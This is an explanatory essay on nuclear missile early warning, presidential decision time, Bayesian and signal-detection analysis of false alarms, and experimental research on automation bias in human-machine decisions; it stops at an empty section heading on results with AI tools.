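# Automation bias and human judgment under time pressure in nuclear crisis decisions

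## How a missile warning reaches a leader, and how little time is left

Nuclear early warning means detecting a missile attack while the missiles are still in the air and telling a country's leaders soon enough for them to act. The United States and the Soviet Union built the first such systems during the Cold War, using radars, satellites, computers and staffed command posts. The United States and Russia still run them, and both keep part of their missile force ready to fire within minutes of an order. In an attack, a machine would detect the missiles first, and people would then have to decide whether to believe the warning.

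Automation bias means giving a machine's output more weight than its accuracy warrants, even against contrary evidence. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice when it is good enough to accept. Either can affect people using a decision-support system, which is software that gives an assessment or recommendation but leaves the choice to the user. A missile warning system is an old and very large example. Nobody has run an experiment on a real nuclear decision, and outsiders rely on official documents, exercises and the accounts of former officers.

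### From the satellite to the president

The American warning chain is by far the best documented. It begins when the US Space Force's infrared satellites detect the hot plume from a large rocket engine, almost immediately after launch. According to *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), ground stations process the data and pass it to NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command in Colorado that watches for attacks on North America; to Strategic Command (STRATCOM) in Nebraska, which is responsible for US nuclear forces; and to the Pentagon's command center, which would send out any launch order. At this stage, officers know the launch point and rough heading. No sensor can detect whether a missile carries a nuclear or a conventional warhead.

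Warning crews have three jobs, according to *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 "Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations"* (Hayes, 2026), which draws on a 2011 STRATCOM document that may since have been replaced. Detection means picking out a launch from background noise such as aurora or solar glare, discrimination means working out whether the launch threatens the United States or its allies, and notification means telling the command centers. Staff can adjust how many anomalous reports come with each job, but according to the instruction, the potential for them "can never be eliminated". A more sensitive setting catches more real launches but also picks up more glare.

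The right setting depends on the missile. For shorter-range missiles aimed at forces abroad, US commanders deliberately accept more false reports in exchange for speed. For an attack on North America, the standard is "unambiguous" warning. Hayes thinks this standard is often misleading because real-world information normally arrives degraded.

The crews cannot launch anything, but they have their own deadline. According to Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, they have three minutes from the first sensor reports to give a preliminary judgment on whether North America is under attack and say how confident they are in it.

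Confirmation comes from radars at five ground sites in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts, which can detect an intercontinental missile in mid-flight about ten minutes after launch, according to Knight-Boyle. The radars help satisfy dual phenomenology, the rule that two types of sensor working on different physical principles should confirm an attack. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) gives radar and infrared satellites as the standard pair. The rule relies on the two being unlikely to produce the same error at once. For example, sunlight on high cloud may trigger a false detection by an infrared sensor, but it gives a radar nothing to track.

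During the Cold War, officers discussed missile warnings in an escalating series of telephone conferences while the sensors kept working. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* describes the lowest level, the Missile Display Conference, which the Pentagon opened while NORAD's command director questioned the sensor sites directly. Above it were the Threat Assessment Conference and then the Missile Attack Conference, which would bring in the president.

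On the morning of 6 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed 2,000 incoming missiles that did not exist. The command ordered its bomber crews to start their engines. The Pentagon opened a Missile Display Conference within two minutes, NORAD declared no confidence in the displays, and the matter went no higher. Hart and Goldwater (1980) investigated this alert and another from three days earlier for the Senate in *Report on Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. According to the defense commentary site Warrior Maven, they found that no Missile Attack Conference had ever met. The fault was in a computer chip downstream of the sensors. Having two kinds of sensor does not prevent such an error, but it does let staff catch it by asking the sensor sites what they have detected.

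Under today's procedure, a warning still passes through lower levels before it reaches the president. General Robert Kehler, a former STRATCOM commander, told Knight-Boyle that officers first bring in advisers to confirm what is happening, then more senior people, and finally, if necessary, the president. In a massive surprise attack, they would probably skip the people in between and call the president immediately.

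The president hears an assessment, with some statement of confidence, rather than studying raw sensor data, and is then briefed on strike options. *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control* (Sankaran, 2019) quotes the physicist Richard Garwin, who thought this left the decision-maker "simply to endorse the claim of the sensors and the communication systems". Legally, though, the president alone can authorize nuclear use and needs nobody's agreement, according to the Congressional Research Service. Military leaders can advise him and must refuse an illegal order, but they cannot overrule a lawful one.

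The president may also have few advisers on the call. Blair reports that in exercises and in real incidents involving North Korea and others, notification often failed to reach key advisers in time, and that sometimes none of them joined, leaving the president alone with the head of STRATCOM.

### The time budget

According to the Congressional Research Service, a missile fired from Russian territory takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast might take half that. Sankaran gives a wider range of eight to 35 minutes, depending on the trajectory.

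In the 30-minute case, radar confirms the attack at around minute ten. American missiles also need time to get clear of their silos. A 1975 RAND report, which the National Security Archive (2019) published, allowed about seven minutes from the president's decision until the missiles reached high altitude. That leaves 13 minutes for officers to find the president, connect him, brief him, hear his decision and check his identity code. For a 15-minute submarine attack, the same calculation leaves four or five minutes if nobody waits for radar and the crews take their full three minutes, and an eight-minute flight leaves no time.

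The 1975 figure may be somewhat long. Knight-Boyle writes that the order goes out within a minute and that the first land-based missiles can launch as little as two minutes after crews receive it.

Published estimates of the president's own share vary a good deal:

| Source | Time left for the president |
|---|---|
| Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* | 2–3 minutes at best |
| Blair | 6 minutes or less in some high-threat situations, after a briefing of perhaps 30 seconds |
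| Congressional Research Service | less than 10 minutes |
| Nuclear Threat Initiative | at most 12 minutes |

Most of the difference between the estimates probably comes from how many minutes each analyst allows for detection, assessment and transmission. All four estimates are reconstructions from procedure, so they describe how the system should run, and nobody has timed a president making the decision for real. Blair writes that even in the really close calls of the Cold War, officers did not notify the president, though they did notify presidents of ambiguous launches several times in the decade or so before 2018.

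The deadline also conflicts with the two-sensor rule. A president could learn of an attack a few minutes after launch, from satellite data alone. Waiting for radar would increase confidence in the warning but use up several of the minutes he has to decide, and Knight-Boyle warns that a president may order a launch before the radar data arrive.

### Why there is a deadline at all

The deadline comes from a policy option called launch under attack, often called launch on warning, which means firing nuclear missiles after an attack is detected but before it lands. American land-based missiles stand in fixed silos whose positions Russia knows. An attack may destroy them and the command system that would order their use, so a president who wants to use them has to decide before the warheads arrive.

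A president who is willing to wait has far longer to decide. The Congressional Research Service notes that he could delay the response because submarines at sea would probably survive an attack.

The National Security Archive recounts that in 1959 the science adviser Jerome Wiesner pointed out that sensors able to detect a Soviet launch could give the United States time to fire its own missiles before the Soviet ones landed. The early radars that followed gave about fifteen minutes' notice, according to the same account. Launching on warning entered the official war plans under Presidents Carter and Reagan. In his memoirs, Reagan wrote of having six minutes "to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar scope" and wondered how anyone could apply reason in that time.

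Defenders of the option say that it adds to deterrence without forcing a launch, because the president can always wait. They also say that he and his advisers would be unlikely to read ambiguous data as an all-out attack. Critics answer that the president would have little choice in practice. General Lee Butler, who once commanded the strategic forces, said that planners had built a system "structured to drive the president invariably toward a decision to launch under attack". Blair calls this pressure "jamming" and says that it still occurs in exercises. The critics have the better evidence, since it comes from people who ran the procedure. However, exercises may not show how a president would act in a real crisis, and nobody has tested the defenders' prediction about how a president would read an unclear warning.

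Much less of the Russian procedure is public. Blair and Panofsky (2007) describe a strict, short deadline on both sides for assessing an attack, with three minutes for the warning crews. The Russian chain runs through the General Staff, and the president, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff all have nuclear briefcases. In the early 1980s, Soviet satellites watched the American missile fields but not the oceans, so only radar could have detected a missile launched from a submarine. In 1983, Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellite command post, reported a warning of American missiles as false.

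### Four ways it can end

A warning is true or false, and leaders believe it or they do not.

| | Leaders believe it | Leaders do not believe it |
|---|---|---|
| **An attack is under way** | They can fire before the warheads land, or take shelter and wait. | A miss. The country may lose its silo missiles, and perhaps its leaders, before anyone gives an order. |
| **No attack is under way** | A false alarm with the worst result. They may start a nuclear war with missiles that nobody can recall. | The false alarm does no damage beyond some frightened officers. |

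An attack that the sensors never report is also a miss. Automation bias makes the outcome in the lower left cell more likely, though it can also cause a miss if the screens stay blank and nobody looks further. Algorithm aversion makes the outcome in the upper right cell more likely.

A country that launches its silo missiles on a false warning starts a war. If it disbelieves a true warning, it mostly suffers an attack that was coming anyway, since launching would not stop the incoming warheads, and it could still retaliate from submarines. Because real attacks are so rare, most alarms may be false even when the warning system is good. The counterargument is that disbelief could weaken deterrence, because an enemy who expected it might be tempted to strike the silos and the leadership first.

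Crews on duty may weigh false reports against missed missiles differently. Under the 2011 instruction, a theater warning team that sends a false report cancels it, while a missed missile counts as "mission failure". Those rules cover regional warning, not an attack on North America, but they suggest that an operator would rather send a false report than miss a missile.

### AI in the warning system now

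Computers have sorted warning data since the 1950s, so whether nuclear warning already uses AI depends partly on how AI is defined. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarizes a February 2025 workshop of 30 specialists, some of them from government. They broadly agreed that AI was already used in parts of the US nuclear command system, mainly in early warning and signals processing. The summary's example is software that combines data from several command centers by following rules written by people, which it calls classic AI. The United States was "likely exploring" machine learning, where software learns patterns from examples. The participants could not tell whether generative AI, the kind behind ChatGPT, was involved.

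*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) seems to contradict this. Shanahan, a US Air Force lieutenant general, sees no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since rule-based data fusion hardly counts as AI by today's usage. But it is also partly factual, since according to a background paper for the workshop, US commands have used narrow AI tools on early-warning data for years. Shanahan worries more about AI's indirect influence. He considers AI in neighboring intelligence and surveillance systems all but certain, and leaders may not know that it shaped the information they receive.

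*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes today's warning systems as semi-automated, with human operators still interpreting the incoming data. More automation is planned. In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to reduce false missile tracks. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and point out connections that analysts might miss.

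Other uses are only proposals so far. Software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or detect a sensor that has started to fail. Sankaran suggested training an algorithm on past false alerts to produce arguments that a new alert is false. There have been few false alerts, so the training would be hard.

Official US policy is to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing and executing a president's nuclear decision. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, from September 2026, says that AI is already beginning to enter parts of the nuclear enterprise and could affect how leaders interpret a warning. It argues that if leaders depend on AI's assessments, or have too little time to manage without them, it is unclear how much control the human in the loop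 has.

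## How much a rare alarm should change a decision-maker's mind

To show that someone trusted a warning too much, one first has to know how much trust it deserved. Bayes' rule, an eighteenth-century result in probability theory, gives a standard. It tells how far a piece of evidence should move a belief, and for odds it is a single multiplication:

odds of attack after the alarm = odds of attack before the alarm × likelihood ratio

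The odds before the alarm come from the base rate, which is the probability of an attack before anyone considers the warning. The likelihood ratio is the probability of an alarm if an attack is under way, divided by the probability of an alarm if there is no attack. Odds of 1 to 4, for example, are equivalent to a probability of 20%.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up, because the real ones are secret or unknown. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, or about one attack in 270 years. A satellite system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on one quiet day in 1,000, so its likelihood ratio is 0.99 divided by 0.001, or 990. An alarm therefore multiplies the odds of an attack by 990, from 1:99,999 to about 1:101, which is still only about a 1% chance that the attack is real.

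When attacks are rare, most alarms can be false even if the sensor is very good. In ten million days with 100 attacks, the satellites would catch 99 of them. They would also raise about 10,000 false alarms, because nearly all the days are quiet and about 0.1% of quiet days produce one. Only about 1% of the alarms would be true, a share statisticians call the positive predictive value.

Now a radar checks the satellite report. It confirms 99% of real attacks and wrongly confirms 1% of false alarms, and its errors are independent of the satellites' errors. Its confirmation has a likelihood ratio of 99, which raises the chance of an attack to only about 50%, even though two excellent sensors agree.

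The base rate of attack is higher in a crisis. If it is 1 in 1,000 per day, the satellite alarm alone means about a 50% chance of attack, and radar confirmation raises that to 99%.

Suppose the radar display repeats half of the satellites' false alarms, perhaps because one faulty computer feeds both. The second alarm's likelihood ratio then falls from 99 to about 2, and the peacetime figure stays near 2%.

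| Chance that the attack is real | Satellite alarm only | Radar confirms, with independent errors | Radar confirms, but repeats half of the false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Peacetime** (1 in 100,000 per day) | 1% | about 50% | 2% |
| **Crisis** (1 in 1,000 per day) | about 50% | 99% | 66% |

Shared errors are much more harmful here than a poor detection rate would be. A radar that missed a third of real attacks but made independent errors would still bring the peacetime figure to about 40%.

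### Errors that both sensors share

Engineers call it a common-cause error when one fault affects both an alarm and the data used to check it. *Launch Under Attack*, a War on the Rocks article by MIT nuclear analysts Natalie Montoya and Scott Kemp, describes one on 9 November 1979. Someone had left a training tape in the NORAD system, and the screens showed 250 and then 2,200 Soviet missiles. The tape also simulated the data that staff needed to confirm the launches, so that data could not show whether the attack was real. A faulty chip caused another such error in June 1980.

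Calling the sensor sites can expose such a fault. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh 1985), a US Navy lieutenant's thesis, reports that in the false alarms of 1978 to 1980 that led to a Threat Assessment Conference, the sites' own displays showed no sign of a launch. By Bayes' rule, if a site would detect 99% of real attacks, a blank display there cuts the odds of attack by a factor of about 100.

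A phone call helps less when the sensors are working properly. Montoya and Kemp point out that Russia has test-fired unarmed missiles from Dombarovsky, a base that also has nuclear missiles in silos. Satellites and radar would both correctly detect a missile launched from there by accident, but neither would show whether it was armed. The two sensors therefore provide independent evidence of a missile, but much less independent evidence of a nuclear attack.

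### Why the same screen means more in a crisis

A leader can reasonably take the same alarm more seriously during a crisis, because an attack was more likely to begin with. NORAD built something like this into its procedures. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, quote Bruce Blair's finding that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence. Positive signs from any two of the three were enough for a high-confidence report. If strategic intelligence was already positive in a tense week, a false alarm from either satellites or radars could therefore have been enough to produce one.

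Whether that rule was sensible depends on how much a crisis raises the risk of attack. In the invented example, a crisis makes an attack 100 times more likely, so it counts for about as much as a detection by an independent radar. If a crisis makes an attack only 10 times more likely, the chance of attack after a satellite alarm in a crisis is 9%, yet NORAD would still have reported high confidence.

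A crisis can also make false alarms more common. Barrett and colleagues, citing Blair, report that NORAD worried an unexplained sensor outage might be sabotage, and would have treated one as a sign of attack during a nuclear crisis. If the crisis in the example also made false alarms ten times as frequent, the satellite alarm would again mean only a 9% chance of attack.

The base rate is itself a guess, because no country has ever launched a nuclear missile attack on another. Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, recommends studying the sequences of events that could lead to a nuclear war, as engineers do for nuclear power plants. Barrett and colleagues cite his rough estimate that deterrence between the United States and Russia fails at a rate of about 1% per year. Lundgren (2018), in *What Are the Odds?*, puts the chance of a nuclear war over 66 years at more than 50%, which is also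 about 1% per year if the risk was constant. Standley, Nuño and Sharpe, in *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria*, start from all wars between states since 1816 and get about a 9% chance per year of an attack on a NATO country, though most of those wars were far smaller than a nuclear war would be.

To judge an alarm, a president needs a base rate that counts only cases in which enemy missiles are really on their way, and none of these figures is quite that. Lundgren's total, for example, includes wars that begin when a country retaliates against an imaginary attack. The type of attack also matters. In August 2026 the Pentagon official Elbridge Colby said that a regional nuclear conflict was a greater danger than a surprise mass strike, according to Gulf News' *Pentagon official warns of regional nuclear war* (2026). If he is right, a warning of a mass strike outside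 a crisis deserves even more suspicion.

The answer depends heavily on the base rate. In the invented example, two independent alarms mean a 73% chance of attack if the base rate is 1% per year, but only 9% if it is one in a million per day. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* makes the general point that such probabilities may be "fuzzy" because so little evidence supports them. Bayes' rule can still show that two people who read the same screen differently are disagreeing about the base rate.

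### How sure is sure enough

Deciding what to do takes more than knowing the odds of an attack. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s, separates sensitivity from the threshold. Sensitivity is how well the evidence distinguishes an attack from everything else. The threshold is how strong the evidence must be before someone raises an alarm or acts.

The usual measure of sensitivity, d′, is z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve. For the invented satellite system, this is 2.33 − (−3.09), or about 5.4. Suppose its operators lower the threshold to catch 99.9% of attacks. The sensors are the same, so d′ stays at 5.4 and the false-alarm rate rises from 0.1% to 1%. The operators catch nine more attacks in every thousand but get ten times as many false alarms. The chance that a peacetime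 alarm signals a real attack falls from 1% to 0.1%.

Better sensors can reduce both kinds of error. Marsh writes that lowering one always raises the other, but that is true only if the sensors stay the same. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) presents the argument that AI could reduce both in early warning, and the opposing argument that automating nuclear systems is highly dangerous.

The right threshold depends on what each mistake would cost. Suppose a president thinks the probability of an attack is p. If he launches, he is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) times the cost of a wrongful launch. If he waits, the expected cost is p times the cost of wrongful inaction. Launching is the better choice only if

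p / (1 − p) > cost of a wrongful launch / cost of wrongful inaction

Under this rule, the president launches when the odds of attack exceed the ratio of the harm from a wrongful launch to the harm from failing to answer a real attack. If the two mistakes are equally bad, a probability just above 50% is enough. If a wrongful launch is ten times worse, he needs 91%, and if it is a thousand times worse, he needs 99.9%. In the hypothetical crisis, even two independent alarms leave the probability of attack below 99.9%.

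A warning crew should need much less evidence to report a possible attack than a president needs to launch, since a false report may lead only to a telephone conference. But the president has to remember that the crew reports on weak evidence. If he treats their report as though it had already met his own standard, he effectively launches on the lower standard they use for reporting.

### What waiting would cost

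The harm from wrongly failing to launch is easy to overstate. It includes only what a launch would have prevented, and launching American missiles doesn't stop the Russian ones. Standley and colleagues use a version of the same rule, measuring harm in combat deaths. They conclude that no achievable false-alarm rate justifies launching on warning if the retaliation could be of any size, but that acting can be rational if the sensors put an upper limit on the coming deaths. Their main case is alert bombers, which commanders can recall. They count deaths from the incoming attack as harm from doing nothing, which would overstate the case for launching silo missiles.

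The dispute over launch under attack is largely about the ratio's denominator, the harm done by waiting. Montoya and Kemp think it is close to zero. They simulated four Russian attacks on the 400 American silos, 10,000 times each, and assumed that every Russian missile worked perfectly. About 205 American missiles survived the smallest attack and about 102 survived the largest, in addition to roughly 1,000 warheads on submarines. Many targets in Russia would also no longer be worth striking, because its silos would be empty. If waiting does almost no harm, the ratio is enormous and hardly any sensor reading justifies a launch. Montoya and Kemp would wait until sensors detect a nuclear explosion.

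War planners have traditionally considered waiting much more harmful. According to the National Security Archive, they classed enemy command centers and missile and air bases as "time urgent" targets and wanted to hit them as soon as warning arrived. A decision-maker who also expects to lose most of the ability to retaliate if they wait will launch at a lower probability of attack, though that probability still has to be high if a mistaken launch would start an all-out nuclear war.

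Deterrence is harder to fit into the ratio. Its benefit comes from what an enemy expects before deciding whether to attack. Once the alarm sounds, either deterrence has already failed or there is no attack, so a president has little reason to lower his threshold to strengthen deterrence. But an enemy who knew this would be harder to deter. According to the Hudson Institute, measures that reduce the risk of deliberate nuclear use may increase the risk of accidents, and vice versa.

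The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review kept the option of launching under attack but stated that the United States "does not rely on a launch-under-attack policy to ensure a credible response". That implies that waiting would do fairly little harm, so the threshold for launching on an alarm should be high. The wording may not last, as the Trump administration had a new nuclear strategy review on the way in August 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026).

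### Models of accidental nuclear war

Several researchers have tried to calculate how often a false alarm would lead to war, with very different results. In *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985) developed a method for estimating the risk of two errors, an accidental strike and a failure to respond, under four policies ranging from launch on warning to launch after the first impact.

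Marsh compared launching on a warning from one type of sensor with waiting for warnings from two. She used a rate of one serious false alarm per year, taken from NORAD's records. A president who launched on one sensor type could face the decision about once a year. If he required two, a second false alarm would have to occur within 27 minutes of the first, to leave three minutes of a 30-minute missile flight for carrying out the order. The chance of that is 27 minutes divided by the minutes in a year, or about 0.00005, so it would happen on average once every 19,467 years.

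That result depends heavily on her assumption that false alarms are independent. If one in a thousand serious false alarms came from a fault that affected both sensor types, the wait would fall to about 1,000 years. The training tape suggests that such faults aren't that rare, although staff caught that one.

Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) argued in *Accidental Nuclear War* that both superpowers believed they would have to adopt launch on warning in a serious crisis, because there would otherwise be almost no time to decide. Using NORAD's data on false alarms, they found about a 50% chance that a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur during a lengthy crisis. They did not estimate how often such crises happen.

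The estimates of 50% in one crisis and once in 19,467 years differ mostly because they count different events as dangerous. Marsh requires two overlapping false alarms, while the crisis model requires only one alarm that staff can't explain in time. She had criticized an earlier model by Sennott and Crissey for counting every Missile Display Conference as a false alarm and for treating retaliation as automatic once time ran out. The second criticism seems right, since a president can always refuse to retaliate. But she assumed peacetime conditions, so her figure is of little use for estimating the risk in a crisis where an alarm from one sensor is enough to be dangerous.

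In the crisis version, the risk depends heavily on how much time staff have to explain a false indication. Barrett and colleagues assume that explaining one takes staff about three and a half minutes on average, with exponentially distributed times. The chance that one is still unexplained after w minutes is then e^(−w/3.5), which is 42% after three minutes and 0.3% after 20. At NORAD's highest yearly count from that period, a 30-day crisis would include about 21 such indications. The chance that at least one is still unexplained at the deadline is nearly 100% if the deadline is three minutes and about 7% if it is 20.

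Barrett and colleagues estimated the yearly risk of a war that starts because the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack. They used a fault tree, a diagram of which events must combine to produce a failure, and ran it 10,000 times with inputs drawn from ranges. They took one crisis about every 50 years as the most likely rate, assumed each crisis lasts 13 to 30 days, and used false-alarm rates from 1977 to 1983. In the preprint, the mean risk is 2% per year and the median is 0.9%, with a 350-fold spread in the 90% range, from 0.02% to 7%.

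The median falls from 0.9% to 0.3% if leaders would never believe an alarm in calm times. It would fall by the same amount if leaders might still believe such an alarm but both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, giving leaders longer to decide. The model treats its inputs as uncorrelated unless it specifies otherwise, so it probably handles common-cause errors poorly.

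The historical record rules out very little of this. Barrett and colleagues calculate that 37 years without such a war rule out, with 95% confidence, only an average risk above 8% per year. The inputs that most affected their results included the time available, the yearly number of serious false alarms and the probability that a leader would launch on one. They had only one case from which to estimate that last probability in calm times, the Norwegian research rocket that Russian radar detected in 1995. They had none for a crisis, so in the appendix they let the probability range from 0 to 1.

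## Why people defer to machine verdicts

Bayes' rule gives the weight a warning deserves. Since the 1990s, psychologists have measured how much weight people give to a machine's output, mostly in flight simulators and medical tasks. They usually give participants an automated aid and another source of evidence, then make the aid give a wrong answer. None of the participants were making decisions about nuclear weapons, and many were students.

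*Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) describes the bias as using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Without an aid, a person checks several instruments before forming a view. An aid provides a view at the start, so checking seems unnecessary and the person turns to other work. They may then miss an instrument that contradicts the aid, or notice it and explain it away.

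Deferring to a machine can lead to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a machine's wrong advice, such as reporting an attack because a faulty screen shows one. An omission error is failing to act on a problem because the machine did not flag it, such as overlooking a strange radar reading because the main display is blank.

Automation bias overlaps with complacency. Roughly, a complacent operator monitors the machine too little, while a biased one accepts its answer in place of other evidence. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, note that researchers had usually studied the two separately, and offer a single model of both based on attention. They found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention.

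### The same task with and without an aid

People miss things even without a machine, so the psychologist Linda Skitka compared performance on the same task with and without an automated aid. She, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the experiment in 1999, and *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, gives the details. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button when their aircraft passed certain points on a map, and responded when a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding.

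Of the 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for the other six. The researchers had told the students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and map were always right.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, out of the six the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of six | 3.92 (65%) | none to follow |
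| Correct responses, out of all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Both groups faced the same six unannounced events. People with the aid missed 41% of them and people without it missed 3%, which is good evidence that the aid caused the omissions. There is no such comparison for the 65% rate of following the aid's wrong advice, but that rate is still high for people who knew that the gauges were always right.

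The students with the aid did better overall, which would be a good reason to keep it in most jobs. Average performance matters less in nuclear warning, where a single failure could start a war.

The students underestimated the aid's accuracy. They guessed that about 82% of its instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94%, yet they still followed most of the wrong ones. People can rely too much on a machine without believing it is especially accurate, so simply reminding a warning crew that the system is fallible may not help much. Students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

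### Pilots and a fire that did not exist

Mosier and colleagues ran a similar test with professional pilots on simulated flights. According to Aviation Today's *Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the researchers reminded the pilots beforehand that five indicators besides the alert message could reveal an engine fire. When the crew-alerting display then showed a false fire message, virtually all the pilots shut the engine down. Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

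Shutting down an engine on weak evidence of fire can be reasonable, because an aircraft can usually fly with one engine off, while a real fire may destroy it. But the pilots said they thought shutting down the engine was the riskier choice, and they did it anyway. A nuclear launch is very different from an engine shutdown, because launching on a false warning would be catastrophic.

Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots describing their decisions were likely to remember expected cues that had never appeared. This makes it harder to reconstruct a false alarm from interviews, because an officer who recalls that a second sensor agreed may be recalling what he expected to see. Such an error could also mislead a commander who asks during an alarm whether anything else confirms the warning, though the pilots' false memories came up only after the flight.

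### Failing to look, or looking and dismissing

Someone who follows a computer's wrong instruction may have ignored the other instruments, or may have read them and trusted the computer more. To find out which, Skitka gave students written scenarios in which a computer and a set of gauges disagreed, and told them how reliable each was. In one scenario, 61 students imagined supervising a nuclear power plant whose reactor might be overheating.

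The average was 0.04 on a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer). Scenarios about an aircraft and a car had averages of 0.01 and −0.01. The students showed no general preference for the computer when they could see both readings and both reliability figures. Skitka concluded that commission errors come mostly from not looking at the other available information.

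If that holds outside the laboratory, showing contrary evidence as prominently as the alarm should prevent some of these errors. But the test was easier than a real crisis because the students had no deadline and knew exactly how reliable each source was. A president hears an assessment that other people have already put together.

The students did lean toward whichever source recommended action. In the power plant scenario, the average was 0.36 (toward the computer) when the computer recommended shutting down the reactor and −0.38 (toward the gauges) when the gauges did. The preference for action was stronger when failing to shut down an overheating reactor could release radiation. But in the car scenario, it disappeared when stopping meant pulling over in a dangerous neighborhood.

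A warning of nuclear attack combines the two conditions, because doing nothing is frightening and acting on a mistake is far worse. We can't tell from these scenarios which fear would influence the decision more.

### Why a good record makes errors harder to catch

People are least likely to catch a machine's errors when it has generally been reliable, according to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, a review of medical AI. Checking takes effort and almost never reveals an error when the machine is reliable, so people gradually check less.

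If operators check a system less as it becomes more reliable, they could cancel out the improvement. Suppose a system is wrong in 100 of every 1,000 reports, and its wary operators check 90% of the reports. If a check always reveals an error, they miss ten errors. Engineers then cut the errors to 20 per 1,000, and the operators relax and check only 10% of the reports. Now they miss 18. If the engineers cut the errors to one per 1,000 and the operators still check 10%, they miss 0.9 on average. That is far fewer than at the start, but each error has a 90% chance of getting past them.

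A more reliable machine is more dangerous only if people's checking falls faster than the error rate. But as the machine becomes more reliable, people become less likely to catch its next mistake, and official assurances about a human in the loop depend on their catching it.

A missile warning system's daily record is a poor guide to whether an alarm is true. The hypothetical satellite system in the previous section is right on 99.9% of quiet days, yet only about 1% of its peacetime alarms are real. Operators who learn to trust it from its daily record are learning almost entirely from days when it correctly showed nothing. According to the medical review, automation bias is reportedly strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal. In missile warning, that would lead operators to miss real attacks.

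The evidence on workload is mixed. Parasuraman and Manzey linked complacency to handling several tasks at once. But *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment with software that warns of prescribing errors, found that neither interruptions nor harder tasks affected automation bias. Participants made both omission and commission errors, though correct alerts greatly reduced prescribing errors.

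### When deferring is reasonable

Nobody can check everything, and a person who defers to a machine more accurate than they are will usually do better. Checking is worthwhile if

chance the machine is wrong × chance the check reveals it × harm avoided > cost of checking

In Skitka's flight experiment, the students should have looked at the gauge, because a glance took little effort and always revealed the error. In nuclear warning, an error could do so much harm that almost any useful check is worth making, and the main drawback is the time it takes. But comparing two displays would almost never reveal a fault in a computer that feeds both.

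Alberdi (2009) objects to the word "over-reliance" because it may misdescribe why people miss what an alerting system fails to flag. Organizations that blame over-reliance respond with training or new procedures, which do not address all the causes. Skitka's study supports the objection, because the students in it underrated the aid but still followed it.

### What a second person and accountability change

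Nuclear procedures rely heavily on involving several people. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether a second person helps, using the same flight task with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. In each pair, the pilot handled the controls while the co-pilot helped monitor the instruments and did multiplication problems. The pairs made as many errors of both kinds as the people working alone. Across the whole experiment, participants followed an average of 3.25 of the six wrong instructions.

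The researchers also tried some remedies. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction made no difference. Students who had learned about automation bias beforehand followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.31 for those told in training that they must verify and 3.84 for those with the usual training. Learning about the bias did not reduce omission errors. This may be because a wrong instruction gives people something to check, but nothing prompts them to look for an unannounced event.

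The participants were students with only five minutes of practice, so a trained warning crew might do better. But a pilot study that NASA ran alongside this one found automation bias in two-person crews as well. People on a conference call are open to the same bias if they are all looking at the same computer's output. Staff can avoid this problem by calling the sensor sites, as they did in June 1980.

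Studies of accountability have had mixed results. Mosier and colleagues tried to make pilots feel accountable, with no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. *Check the box!*, an experiment with an AI tool for screening job applicants, found that making people responsible for the decision did not lead them to check more or choose better. A president could hardly be more accountable for a launch, but these results give little reason to think that accountability alone would make him question a warning.

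### Results with AI tools

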